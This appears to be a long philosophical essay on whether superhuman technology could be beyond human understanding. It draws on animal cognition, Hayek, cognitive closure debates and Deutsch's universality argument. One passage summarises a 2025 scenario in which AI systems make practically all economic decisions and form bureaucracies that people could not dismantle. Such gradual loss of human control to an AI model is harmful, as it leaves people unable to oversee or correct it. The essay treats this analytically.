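Even within one species, an animal that is good at one mental task is not always good at another. In *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird*, Logan (2016) tested great-tailed grackles on two kinds of problem that required them to change their behaviour. Birds that were flexible on one were not reliably flexible on the other, and the quickest problem solvers were not the most flexible. She tested only a handful of birds, so she could have missed a weak connection between the abilities.

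The comparison with reptiles can still hold even if minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. It requires only that superhuman minds exceed human minds in the abilities that matter for technology, as humans exceed lizards in those that matter for economics. A squirrel's memory for nuts does not help it trade, and humans might likewise keep some talents that would not help them understand superhuman technology.

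Kelly's objection is a bigger problem for the inference from the gap between reptiles and humans to another gap above humans. Without a ladder, the fact that humans have concepts that lizards lack does not imply that there are concepts humans lack, or indicate how large such a gap would be. Placing reptiles and humans on different rungs of a ladder makes it seem obvious that there are further rungs, each with its own concepts. Without the ladder, someone who believes there are concepts humans lack has to argue for them separately.

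### What it takes to have the concept of a price

The argument also depends on what it means to understand an economy. A price is the amount of one thing that somebody will accept in exchange for another. Understanding prices requires understanding that things can have owners, that an owner may give up one thing to get another, and that the amounts can vary. A lizard can learn that pushing a disc leads to food, but it shows no sign of understanding any of this.

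Monkeys get further than reptiles in understanding an economy. Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to exchange small metal discs for food (*How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, 2006). Each monkey received a budget of discs and chose between experimenters who sold different foods. When the price of one food fell, so that a disc bought more of it, the monkeys spent their discs to get more of that food, as human shoppers usually do.

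The monkeys also shared a human bias. People tend to dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, even when the only difference is how someone presents the offer. In one test, one seller showed a monkey one piece of apple and sometimes added a second, while another showed two pieces and sometimes took one away. Both handed over the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the first seller.

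The monkeys could not eat the discs and valued them only because someone would take them in exchange. They also kept track of how much a disc would buy. These two abilities cover much of what a person does at a market stall. But the experimenters set the prices, and the monkeys did not need to know why a price had changed. The study provides no evidence that they could have understood a loan, in which a trader takes ten discs today and promises to return eleven next week.

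The capuchins show that an animal can have part of a concept, which the comparison with reptiles does not allow for. People might have a similar partial grasp of a superhuman invention. They could learn what to put in and what to expect back, and adjust sensibly when this changed, without ever learning why the invention worked that way. They would know how to use it but would not be able to follow an explanation of it. That would be a serious limit, but they would still understand the invention much better than a lizard understands an economy.

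### Nobody sees the whole economy

Humans have the concepts of price and loan, but this doesn't mean anyone understands the economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipping agent knows which boats are half empty this week, and a factory manager knows which machine could do another job. Much of this is knowledge of particular times and places that nobody writes down, and it may be out of date by the time a central office collects it.

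Hayek thought that prices let people act on this knowledge without possessing it. In his example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply fails, and the price of tin rises. Manufacturers who use tin don't need to know which of the two happened. They see that tin costs more and use less of it, perhaps by switching to another material. The price of that material then rises, and its users economise as well. People across the economy adjust to an event that hardly any of them have heard of.

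Like the gecko in the bank, these manufacturers respond to the effects of a distant event without knowing what it was. But the gecko could not understand any price even if someone explained it, whereas a manufacturer can ask a supplier why tin is expensive, learn that a mine has flooded, and understand the answer completely. The manufacturer could understand almost any other price in the same way, although nobody could ask about all of them.

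The comparison with reptiles merges these two failures. The gecko cannot understand any part of the economy because it lacks a concept. The manufacturer has the concepts and can understand each part, but cannot survey the whole. A person who says "we will be like reptiles in an economy" means the gecko's failure, but the evidence that usually comes to mind, such as the bewildering size of modern finance or software, supports the manufacturer's.

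Scientists already make discoveries that no one person fully understands, as they did with the Higgs boson. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni doubts that any single neuroscientist will ever understand the brain, however much the field discovers, unless humans somehow merge with artificial intelligence.

The two failures are not entirely separate, because failing to survey the whole could also leave people without some of the concepts they need to understand it. This gives the pessimist a better argument than the gecko comparison does. Some concepts describe patterns that appear only in the whole. A shopper in one town can see that bread costs more, but inflation is a general rise in prices, and somebody had to compare many prices over time to notice it. A mind that could follow every transaction in the world might notice many more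 such patterns, for which people have no words.

Inflation also shows how people have dealt with this difficulty so far. Statisticians record the prices of a few hundred common goods, weight each by how much households spend on it, and publish a single number. People can understand this number without seeing every purchase, and schools teach it to teenagers. Human brains were sufficient because the pattern kept its meaning when summarised. An index like this would not help people understand patterns in a superhuman economy if those patterns depended on thousands of quantities at once and lost their meaning in any summary.

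Failing to predict an economy is different from failing to understand it, as with Deep Blue's moves. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who writes about money and law, observed that if a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market is already a continuous singularity, and so is most of the weather. People can predict some things about markets as a whole. For example, investors have good reason to expect share prices to rise over several decades, even if they have no idea what will happen on any given day. But Szabo's main point stands, and an economy that humans could not predict would not be new.

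### An economy that only machines can follow

The comparison is strongest when the superhuman technology is itself an economy, run by and for nonhuman minds. Two works of fiction describe such an economy, and they depict quite different kinds of incomprehension. They show what the claim would involve, but they are not evidence that such an economy could exist.

Part of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) takes place in the 2070s, when new artificial intellects have worked out a better theory of wealth than the free market. Their system, Economics 2.0, allocates resources so efficiently that capitalism collapses. Companies and group minds that adopt it trade with one another on the best possible terms, and it becomes more attractive as more of them join. Amber Macx, a main character, rules a small state near Jupiter that joins too late and ends up poor and then abandoned.

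Her son Sirhan explains why people cannot simply adapt. Workers with outdated skills might hope to live on their investments, but even knowing how to invest in the new system is "beyond an unaugmented human". "You can't retrain as a seagull, can you," he says, and he thinks retraining for Economics 2.0 is just as hard.

Stross also addresses the objection that people could enhance their minds. Some characters have moved their minds into computers, where they can copy themselves and think faster, but they remain human and still cannot compete. Others add extensions that let them take full advantage of the system. This breaks up the continuous story that makes them conscious people and leaves a log of bids and requests between software agents. The literary scholar Marszalski (2021), discussing the novel in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, concludes that joining such an economy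 amounts to suicide for humans. Vinge's exception for people who enhance themselves fails in Stross's novel, because whatever ends up understanding Economics 2.0 is no longer the same person.

If that were true of a real technology, it would support the fourth premise of the larger argument, that no tool or enhancement can enable humans to form the necessary concepts. But Stross asserts it through a character without giving a reason, and the novel never describes a concept that its readers cannot form. It explains Economics 2.0 using ordinary economic ideas: bids, requests and the allocation of resources. The characters even exploit the system. They have brought home an alien creature whose nearest human equivalent is a cross between a pyramid scheme and an email scam. When Amber's mother hands it over to the family's creditors, one character predicts a bubble and a crash within twelve hours.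 People who can follow that plan understand more about Economics 2.0 than a gecko understands about a human economy.

A human novelist could hardly have done otherwise, since a book written by a human can't contain a concept that no human can form. Vinge met the same obstacle when he tried to write about an amplified human. Fiction of this kind will always make superhuman ideas look more comprehensible than they are supposed to be in the story, so the characters' success isn't evidence against the claim either.

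In *A Book*, a blog review of the novel, the reviewer asks why Economics 2.0 should be different in kind from modern finance. The example given is the collateralised debt obligation, an investment at the centre of the subprime mortgage crisis. A bank pools thousands of loans and sells claims on the repayments. Buyers of the safest claims are paid first, and buyers of the riskiest lose money first if borrowers default. A patient outsider can learn this, though it seems arcane at first. The question puts the burden on Stross to explain what would be different, but it does not settle whether anything would be. Human bankers invented these investments, and other humans had to be able to buy them. Machines trading with each other would not have that reason to keep their contracts understandable to humans.

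In a scenario published in 2025, the blogger L Rudolf L describes a more familiar kind of confusion. By the mid-2030s, AI systems have taken over office work and robots are taking over manual work. Politicians in the European Union discuss paying everyone the same basic income, but interest groups seeking special treatment for their own members block it. By 2036 practically everyone lives on some kind of state payment, distributed through a patronage network so complicated that humans without help from AI "literally could not understand" it.

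The scenario claims a limit only on what people can understand unaided, and it allows that a person with an AI assistant could make sense of the network. The network's history suggests that its parts are understandable, since each payment began as a political bargain in which somebody agreed to give a group the money or status it wanted. Suppose there were 13,500 such schemes, or 500 for each of the 27 member states. At an hour per scheme, one person would need nearly seven years of full-time work to read them all, and many of the rules would have changed by then. As in Hayek's problem, nobody could survey the whole, but a recipient who asked why her own payment had fallen could still get an answer she understood.

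Later in the scenario, the machines' economy outgrows the human one. Robots do the work of about a billion people in 2035 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. By then, the world's manufacturing output is worth more than a thousand times what it was in 2025. Much of this activity has almost no connection with anything a human wants. A few people still own it on paper, but AI systems make practically all the decisions. The owners see their wealth rising and have no reason to stop the activity, but they no longer understand it.

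The owners' ignorance has a different cause from the gecko's. They stopped following events because they had delegated the decisions and the results looked good, and the scenario doesn't describe them as unable to understand an explanation. An owner who asked why a particular mine had opened might well get a clear answer. Acting on it would be harder, because in some places the AI bureaucracies are so entrenched that people probably could not dismantle them.

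## The argument from animal limits to human limits

The second premise in the case for incomprehensible technology is that a fixed mental capacity makes some concepts permanently impossible to understand. Its best-known defenders were philosophers and linguists writing about subjects other than technology. They noticed that every other animal has limits on what it can understand, and saw no reason to make an exception for humans. The objections to the comparison with reptiles don't apply to their argument, because it doesn't rank minds from lower to higher or depend on the layers of the neocortex.

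### Spiders, rats and prime numbers

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a short version of this argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A creature learns with the mental equipment it was born with, which restricts the concepts it can acquire. If this is true of humans, there are thoughts they cannot think, a condition Fodor called epistemic boundedness. He pointed out that people readily accept the same conclusion about other species, and would not be persuaded by an abstract proof that spiders must be able to understand the true science of the world.

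The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. His standard example, which he and Andrea Moro discuss in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, is a rat that can learn quite complicated mazes but can never learn to turn right at every prime number. In such a maze, the rat should turn right at junctions 2, 3, 5 and 7 and left at the others up to 10. It might memorise those ten turns, but it would not know what to do at junction 11, because it lacks the concept of a prime number and nobody can give it that concept. Chomsky asks why humans, unless they are "some kind of angels", should not have limits too.

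He cites no experiment, though few people would expect the rat to succeed. In an ordinary maze, humans have little advantage over rodents. Guimaraes, Zheng and Perona (2025) put people in a virtual version of a branching maze that earlier researchers had built for mice, and found that the two species performed about equally well and learned in similar ways. A failure reflects a permanent limit only if it persists after teaching. A person who had never studied arithmetic would also fail the prime-number maze, but a teacher could explain prime numbers to that person in an afternoon, whereas the rat would fail however long it was taught.

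In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) also argues that whatever enables an organism to develop in one way prevents it from developing in others. For example, the genes that give humans arms and legs also rule out wings. He thinks minds work the same way, so the existence of mysteries that humans cannot solve is a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

Chomsky's work on language shows how this might happen. A child hears a limited number of sentences, and countless grammars would fit them all. A child who considered all those grammars could never settle on the right one. Children learn quickly because their minds consider only certain kinds of grammar, which also means they could not acquire a language with any other kind. Chomsky concludes that people should be grateful for their limits, since a mind without any would learn nothing.

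This is a good argument about what people pick up naturally, but it is less clear that it applies to what they can work out deliberately. Andrea Moro, the linguist in the conversation with Chomsky, has run experiments on "impossible" languages, which human brains process differently from natural ones. Somebody had to write down the rules of those languages first, so people can state and discuss rules that no child would absorb as a native speaker.

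### McGinn's cognitive closure

Colin McGinn calls such a limit cognitive closure. *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) explains that a mind is closed to a theory if it cannot form the theory's concepts, so closure depends on the kind of mind. A monkey may understand things that a rat cannot, and humans understand things that a monkey cannot, such as what an electron is. Electrons still exist, so a mind's inability to conceive of something is no evidence that the thing is unreal or magical.

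McGinn also describes a mind that could sense its own limits. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that all ideas are copies of sensations. McGinn thinks this is wrong about people, but he imagines a creature for which it is true. The creature could never form the concept of an atom, because it could never see or touch one. It might still notice that ice melts and wonder why, and it would be permanently puzzled by a question that humans can answer with physics.

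McGinn believes humans are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, and he sees only two ways to look for it. People can examine their own experience, but introspection doesn't reveal how experience depends on the brain. Or they can study the brain through the senses, which show them objects in space, and the theories they devise to explain such objects will contain only more physical concepts. If neither route leads to the property, humans are closed to it.

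McGinn has since offered a more general argument. In *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure*, he observes that the visual cortex, like the heart, is a specialised organ and cannot perform every mental task, and he asks whether the brain as a whole is limited too. But a whole can often do what none of its parts can. A pocket calculator can do long division, although no single component of it can. Even a specialised part can serve purposes it did not evolve for. The visual cortex evolved long before writing, yet people use it to read.

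### People who never pass the age of nine

Animals are an awkward comparison because they have no language in which to ask for an explanation. The philosopher Thomas Nagel avoided this problem in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by comparing humans with other humans.

Nagel imagined a species of people whose mental age never rises above nine. They talk, count and know a good deal about their surroundings, and most of what they say would translate easily into an adult's language. But they cannot understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or general relativity. Ordinary adults living beside them could truthfully say that these people were unable to understand some facts about the world.

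Nagel then imagined a world without the adults. Nobody in it understands relativity, but gravity still bends light, and the nine-year-olds still cannot grasp why. So there can be facts that no living creature is able to conceive. Finally, he imagined higher beings who understand things humans cannot, just as adults understand things the nine-year-olds cannot. These beings could truly say that some facts are beyond human understanding, and this would remain true if the beings did not exist. Nagel thought that there probably were such facts.

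Nagel's example is better than Yampolskiy's five-year-old, who will grow up and understand. It shows that a permanent limit is a coherent idea, even for creatures with language and curiosity. It doesn't show that humans have one, because Nagel stipulates that his people will never learn relativity. Real nine-year-olds struggle with relativity partly because they lack the mathematics, and most of them later acquire some. Nagel doesn't investigate whether people with permanently childlike minds could learn it in small steps, given a thousand years and plenty of paper.

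### Why evolution might have left gaps

David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects that his dog cannot imagine that the can holding its food comes from processed rocks. In an excerpt published by the institute, he wonders which ideas are as far beyond him as that one is beyond the dog. He gives two main reasons for thinking such ideas exist.

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks why abstract intelligence is so rare. Many other abilities that need complicated machinery are common among animals, such as finding one's way by sight, fighting off microbes or following one voice in a noisy crowd. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the disadvantages of high intelligence usually outweigh its benefits. Gram for gram, the brain uses far more energy than almost any organ except the heart and liver. Humans should therefore have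 evolved only as much intelligence as social omnivores needed in the forests and savannas of Africa. If a complete science requires some ability that never helped those ancestors survive, humans probably don't have it.

Wolpert allows for one exception, which weakens the conclusion considerably. An ability that did not help humans survive could still have arisen as a side effect of one that did. Humans worked out particle physics, although knowing it did not help their ancestors survive. Either evolution gave humans more ability than survival required, or the abilities required for survival were also enough for particle physics. Without a list of the side effects, nobody can tell which abilities humans lack.

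Wolpert recognises the difficulty. He suggests that language, other aids to thought and technology have reinforced one another, so that human abilities grew much faster than genes alone would allow. But he doubts that this process has created any wholly new kind of ability. He writes that the apparent chasm between hunting on the savanna and modern physics may be only a "small divot" compared with what will always remain unknown. That could be true, but it would be hard to test because it depends on what counts as a new kind of ability. Algebra, for example, might be a new kind or an extension of counting and talking.

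The energy argument gives a reason to expect machines to differ from people. Designers can supply an artificial mind with far more power than a hunter could have obtained from food, so energy need not limit it as it limited the evolution of the human brain. But the machine would not necessarily use the extra capacity to form concepts that humans cannot.

### Counting the limited species

Wolpert's other argument is statistical. People can be sure that every other species lacks some ability needed to understand reality fully, because none of them could follow human science. Humans are the only species for which this is unknown. Wolpert proposes treating all the others as data and applying Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that an unbroken run of identical results will continue. He admits that this is crude.

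After *n* results that are all the same, the rule gives the chance that the next one will match as

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The formula comes from assuming that a fixed proportion *p* of species is limited, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely to begin with. The chance of finding *n* limited species in a row is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. The chance of finding *n* + 1 in a row averages 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives Laplace's rule.

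With no data, the chance that humans are limited is 1/2. One limited species raises it to 2/3, ten raise it to 11/12, and a thousand raise it to 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. Wolpert speaks of billions of species, which would leave less than one chance in a billion that humans are the exception.

The same rule would have misled an observer just before humans evolved. If a thousand species had come and gone without doing science, the rule would have given a 1001/1002 chance that the next one would do none either. If that next species was *Homo sapiens*, the forecast was wrong. A larger sample would only have made the observer more confident. After *n* species without science, the rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that none of the next *m* will do any. After a billion such species, it gives a 99.9% chance that none of the next million will do science.

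Laplace's rule allows for rare exceptions, so one bad forecast does not refute it, but the failure does suggest that humans are the wrong species to apply it to. The rule assumes that the forecaster knows only the results for earlier species. But people know a lot about humans, including that they have already broken one of the longest runs on record. The species in the sample are also related to each other. A thousand beetle species inherited much of their nervous system from the same ancestors, so they are not a thousand separate tests.

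Wolpert could answer that doing some science is much easier than understanding everything, and that humans might be the first species able to do only the easier task. That may well be right. But all the species in his sample failed at the easier task, so their failures are poor evidence about how far the first species to succeed at it will go.

He also argues that, apart from mass extinctions, the range of mental abilities across all species seems only to have grown, and that if it keeps growing, future organisms will have kinds of ability that no living species has. But humans already lack some abilities that other species have, and lacking an ability is different from being unable to understand what it achieves. Chomsky notes that people cannot navigate as ants and bees do but can sometimes match these feats with instruments.

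### Whether understanding a question puts its answer within reach

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) questioned the comparison with animals in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, his review of McGinn's book. He agreed that a monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but pointed out that it cannot understand the question either. It "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Humans, however, are baffled by consciousness and can explain at length what puzzles them. Dennett argued that McGinn's case needed an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

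Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that no creature could fully understand a problem without being able to conceive of any possible solution. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) sets out his reasoning. Someone who understands the question "What is John's weight?" may not know the answer, but knows that "150 pounds" could be the answer and "yes" could not. Logicians identify a question by the set of its possible answers. If problems and solutions are related in the same way, a person who cannot conceive of any possible solution has not fully understood the problem. Rats, for example, don't understand the problems of trigonometry any more than they understand the solutions.

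This works well for weights, because anyone who understands the question already has every concept the answer could contain. It works less well for "why" questions. People wondered why magnets attract iron for more than two thousand years before anyone had heard of electrons. They understood the question well enough to investigate it, but would not have recognised the modern answer as an answer without first learning a lot of physics. So someone can understand a question before having the concepts needed to answer it, which means the connection between questions and answers is looser than Kriegel's argument needs. The example does not establish closure, though, because people later acquired those concepts.

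Nagel's nine-year-olds are the kind of creature Dennett asked for, since they could ask why magnets attract iron. But they are imaginary, and Dennett wanted an empirical example.

Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, argues that McGinn's analogy between animals and humans can survive Dennett's objection. He distinguishes two kinds of closure in animals. In linguistic closure, an animal cannot grasp something because it would need language to understand the relevant questions. Dennett's objection applies to this kind, because humans have language. In non-linguistic closure, whether the animal can understand questions is irrelevant, so the human ability to ask them does not break the analogy.

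Dennett himself wrote in 1996 that a chimpanzee may readily grasp something that is inaccessible to a dog. Neither animal can ask a question in words, so a lack of questions doesn't explain why the dog fails where the chimpanzee succeeds. The dog's mind must fall short in some other way, and human minds might fall short in that way too. Also, understanding a question about something requires little knowledge of it. Demircioglu notes that a person can ask what physicists mean by "space-time" while knowing nothing else about it.

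The reply succeeds, but it shows only that limits on human understanding are a possibility worth taking seriously, not that they are probable. Demircioglu compares McGinn's reasoning with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they receive sunlight and some have moons. Dennett accepted that humans might never understand some phenomena, and Kriegel thought no evolved mind could be immune to every kind of ignorance. They mainly objected to McGinn's confidence that he had found an example.

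Dennett also argued from language. Chomsky and Fodor both hold that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. If people can understand every sentence, Dennett asked, why not the ones that state the solution to the problem of consciousness? Chomsky's answer to a similar argument by the physicist David Deutsch applies here. An infinite set can still leave things out. None of the infinitely many English sentences is Greek, and the infinite set of whole numbers does not contain one half.

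McGinn also notes in *Cognitive Closure Generalized* that sentences easily become too long or too involved to follow. A reader can work around this limit by breaking up a long sentence on paper. Vocabulary is a more serious problem for Dennett's view, because someone who knows English grammar still cannot understand a sentence about "spin" or "liquidity" without first acquiring the concept. The claim that people can understand every sentence therefore assumes that they can acquire every concept, which is the point in dispute.

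All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Wolpert suspects that this reflects the way humans happen to talk, and he raises the possibility that reality has features no such string can capture. That would matter less for technology designed by digital computers, because they also store everything as finite strings of symbols. People could at least print out the designs, though they might not understand them.

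### Bafflement as evidence

Much of the case for human closure rests on how baffling certain problems feel. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) accuse McGinn of equivocation. He wants to show that humans cannot produce a true theory of consciousness, but they say he describes only confusion, in which the head spins and every proposed explanation seems bizarre. At most, this is what they call psychological closure. In terms that Boudry and Vlerick use elsewhere, people would lack intuitive understanding but could still have representational access.

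The feeling can also mislead in the opposite direction. Someone may have an excellent intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes around the Earth, and still be wrong about the solar system.

Chomsky's favourite historical example, the response to Newton's theory of gravity, fits their argument better than his own. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries thought of the world as a machine whose parts move by pushing one another. They counted a theory as intelligible only if a skilled craftsman could in principle build a model of it. Newton's gravity acted across empty space with nothing pushing, and Newton himself called this an absurdity that no competent thinker could accept. According to Chomsky, scientists never overcame the difficulty, but gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He thinks the difficulty may be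 a permanent mystery.

Even if gravity is a mystery in this sense, that has hardly hindered engineering. People used Newton's theory to predict eclipses and send spacecraft to the Moon. Einstein's theory explains gravity without the pull across empty space that Newton found absurd. If a superhuman technology were mysterious only in the way gravity is, human engineers might still learn a theory of it at university and use that theory every day.

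McGinn has an answer to the charge of equivocation, because his argument is about where concepts come from, not how baffled people feel. If neither introspection nor observation could ever suggest the right concept, nobody would write down the correct theory. His case therefore depends on whether those two sources of concepts are as limited as he thinks. McGinn says that an explanation would need concepts at a level between experience and the physical brain, and that inventing them is probably beyond us. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists were already using such concepts when they described the mind in terms of software. Whether software concepts explain consciousness is still controversial, but their existence shows that people can invent concepts for things they neither see nor introspect.

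The other evidence that a problem lies beyond human reach is a long history of failing to solve it. In *too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's book for the London Review of Books, Fodor described pessimism as an inference from an unbroken history of failure, and optimism as the observation that hopeless problems are sometimes solved when somebody has a good idea. He thought nobody had yet had a good idea about consciousness.

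Claims that a problem is permanently beyond human understanding have sometimes been wrong. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that humans could never have a true science of matter, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks mistaken. Chomsky himself gives a similar example from chemistry. In 1927 Bertrand Russell observed that physicists could not yet derive the laws of chemistry from those of physics. They could not have done so with the physics they had, but quantum mechanics soon changed physics, and the two sciences fitted together. A scientist in 1920 who inferred a permanent limit from decades of failure would have been wrong, even though nobody then had the concepts needed to solve the problem.

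### Concepts that nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of wholly alien concepts makes sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he asked what it would mean for creatures to describe the world truly in a language that nobody could translate into ours. People explain what makes a foreign sentence true by restating it in their own language. The French sentence "La neige est blanche", for example, is true if and only if snow is white. Nobody could do this for any sentence of an untranslatable language, so there would be no reason to think that the creatures were saying anything true, or that their noises were a language.

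Davidson thought partial failures of translation were possible but had to be limited. An interpreter who decides that foreigners mean something unusual by one word must already understand many of their other words and assume they are right about most everyday things. Interpreters can therefore recognize differences in concepts only when they agree with the foreigners about much else.

Nagel replied to Davidson with his example of the nine-year-olds. Suppose one of them wonders whether there are truths that nobody like him could ever understand, and a friend uses Davidson's argument to tell him that the idea is meaningless. An adult can see that the friend is wrong, because relativity is such a truth. If the argument fails for nine-year-olds, adults have no good reason to trust it when they apply it to themselves. Nagel also objected more generally to any argument that makes the extent of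 reality depend on what humans can conceive.

Davidson's argument is strongest against concepts that have nothing in common with human ones, but the claim about superhuman technology does not require such concepts. Adults can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, but the reverse is not true. People might be in the nine-year-olds' position with a superhuman engineer. It could explain most of a design clearly in perfect English, then reach a step that English had no words for, and be unable to teach people any. People and the engineer would share enough background to meet Davidson's conditions for recognising a language, but people would still have reached a limit on what they could understand.

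### Where a human limit might lie

It is therefore plausible that there are things no human brain could understand. Chomsky is right that a mind shaped to learn some things easily should be bad at others, and the objections do not show that human concepts extend to everything. But the comparison with animals does not show where the limit is, because Laplace's rule gives the same probability, 1001/1002, whether humans could understand everything except one obscure fact or almost nothing.

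Defenders of the argument mostly give old philosophical problems as examples. McGinn lists consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and the possibility of knowledge. Chomsky adds voluntary action and the creative use of language. People have made bridges, vaccines and computers without solving any of these problems. Some future technology, such as a device for designing new kinds of conscious experience, might depend on solving one. But most engineering seems to need other kinds of knowledge, and none of these writers gives an example of an engineering concept that humans cannot acquire.

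The limits of other species are weak evidence about the limits of a species that has mastered writing and arithmetic. Someone who expects superhuman technology to be incomprehensible could argue that every other species' limits exclude useful technology. A chimpanzee cannot understand an air conditioner, let alone improve one, and if human limits were similar, they might well exclude useful technology too. But chimpanzees fail much earlier, at writing and arithmetic, which is roughly where humans began to build their more complicated machines. Their failure only shows what happens to a species that never gets that far.

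Some strange products of a superhuman mind would still be within the limit of human understanding. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper about the possibly alien minds of language models, distinguishes ideas that humans were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them from concepts that humans cannot represent. An alien scientific hypothesis may belong to the first group. Once somebody has stated it, human scientists can test it and add it to what they know. A superhuman engineer could produce an enormous number of inventions using only ideas from the first group, and we can't estimate from the comparison with animals how many of its inventions would require concepts from the second.

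## The argument that humans can understand anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If Deutsch is right, a fixed mental capacity affects how quickly people can understand something but not whether they can, and the second premise of the case for incomprehensible technology is false.

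### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch divides the argument into a part about hardware and a part about software in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Together with the book, it comes to this:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. Every other mind also runs on some computer, so its hardware can be better than a brain only in speed and memory.
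4. People can add speed and memory, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
5. People are also "universal explainers". The ability to create explanations is completely general, and no mind can have a more general one.

It follows that no other mind, artificial or alien, could have an explanation that people could never understand.

### How a computer can be universal

When Alan Turing wrote about computation in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations with pencil and paper. Turing tried to describe everything such a person needs. As Rule and Piantadosi explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025), he allowed only a finite number of symbols because he thought a person could handle only so many without confusion.

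The result was an imaginary machine with a long paper tape divided into squares. The machine reads the symbol in one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

A very small table is enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the right-hand digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

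That machine can only add one. But a table of rules is itself a list of symbols, so a tape can hold it. Turing designed a machine that reads the table of any other machine, along with that machine's starting tape, and then carries out the rules. This machine is universal because it can do whatever any Turing machine can. Programmable computers work on the same principle, which is why one laptop can both play chess and calculate taxes.

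Even a simple system can be universal. Rule 110, for example, consists of a row of black and white cells that all update at once. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black. A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Every other cell stays as it is. With the right starting row, these rules can carry out any computation, though very slowly.

Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step method can. Nobody can prove this, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea, but no one has found a counterexample. Unless physics permits computations that a Turing machine can't do, a laptop could therefore compute anything a superhuman computer could, given enough time and memory.

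A person can learn Rule 110 in a few minutes and apply it on squared paper, so a person with enough paper and time is universal too. A brain on its own is not strictly universal because its memory is finite, as a commenter objects in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum discussion of passages from the book. But the same is true of every laptop, and Deutsch explicitly sets aside limits of speed and memory. His claim about the brain holds if it means a person with a supply of paper.

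### Following instructions without understanding them

A person can run a program without understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known illustration in 1980. Somebody who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside push questions in Chinese through a slot. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe, and pushes them back. If the rules are good enough, readers outside will think a fluent Chinese speaker wrote the answers, but the person in the room understands neither the questions nor the answers.

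Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program. Critics replied that the room as a whole, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. Who is right hardly matters for Deutsch's argument, because both sides accept that the person following the rules doesn't understand Chinese. If the rulebook contained the program of a superhuman engineer, a person could work through it and eventually write out the design of a new kind of reactor. If anything understood the reactor, it would be the whole system of person, book and paper, rather than the person alone.

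A commenter in the forum discussion says that he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten, and so could have performed any computational operation. But he would not have known why he was performing it, and if he had forgotten a step, he could not have worked it out again.

Working by hand would also take far too long. At one operation a second, 10<sup>15</sup> operations take about 32 million years. A modern AI chip can perform roughly that many in a second. If all eight billion people alive divided the work perfectly, they would need about 35 hours to reproduce that one second, and each of them would know only what was on their own sheet of paper. Deutsch's remedy is to use computers, but a faster computer only produces the reactor design sooner, without helping anyone understand it.

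Universality guarantees that a person can follow each step of a superhuman program, since each step is as simple as changing a digit. But to understand the program, a person also has to see what many steps achieve together.

Combinatory logic, another universal system, shows how different following rules is from knowing what they will do. One version has only two operations, K and S. K takes two things and keeps the first, so K*xy* becomes *x*. S takes three things and rearranges them, using the third twice, so S*xyz* becomes *xz*(*yz*). SKK*x* therefore becomes K*x*(K*x*), which becomes *x*, so SKK returns whatever it receives. Anyone can check both steps, but few people would have guessed the result from the rules. Rule and Piantadosi count people's mastery of combinatory logic as evidence that human minds are universal. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), calls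 the same operations almost impenetrably difficult for most humans. These claims are compatible, because people can apply the rules correctly without having any feel for what a long expression will do.

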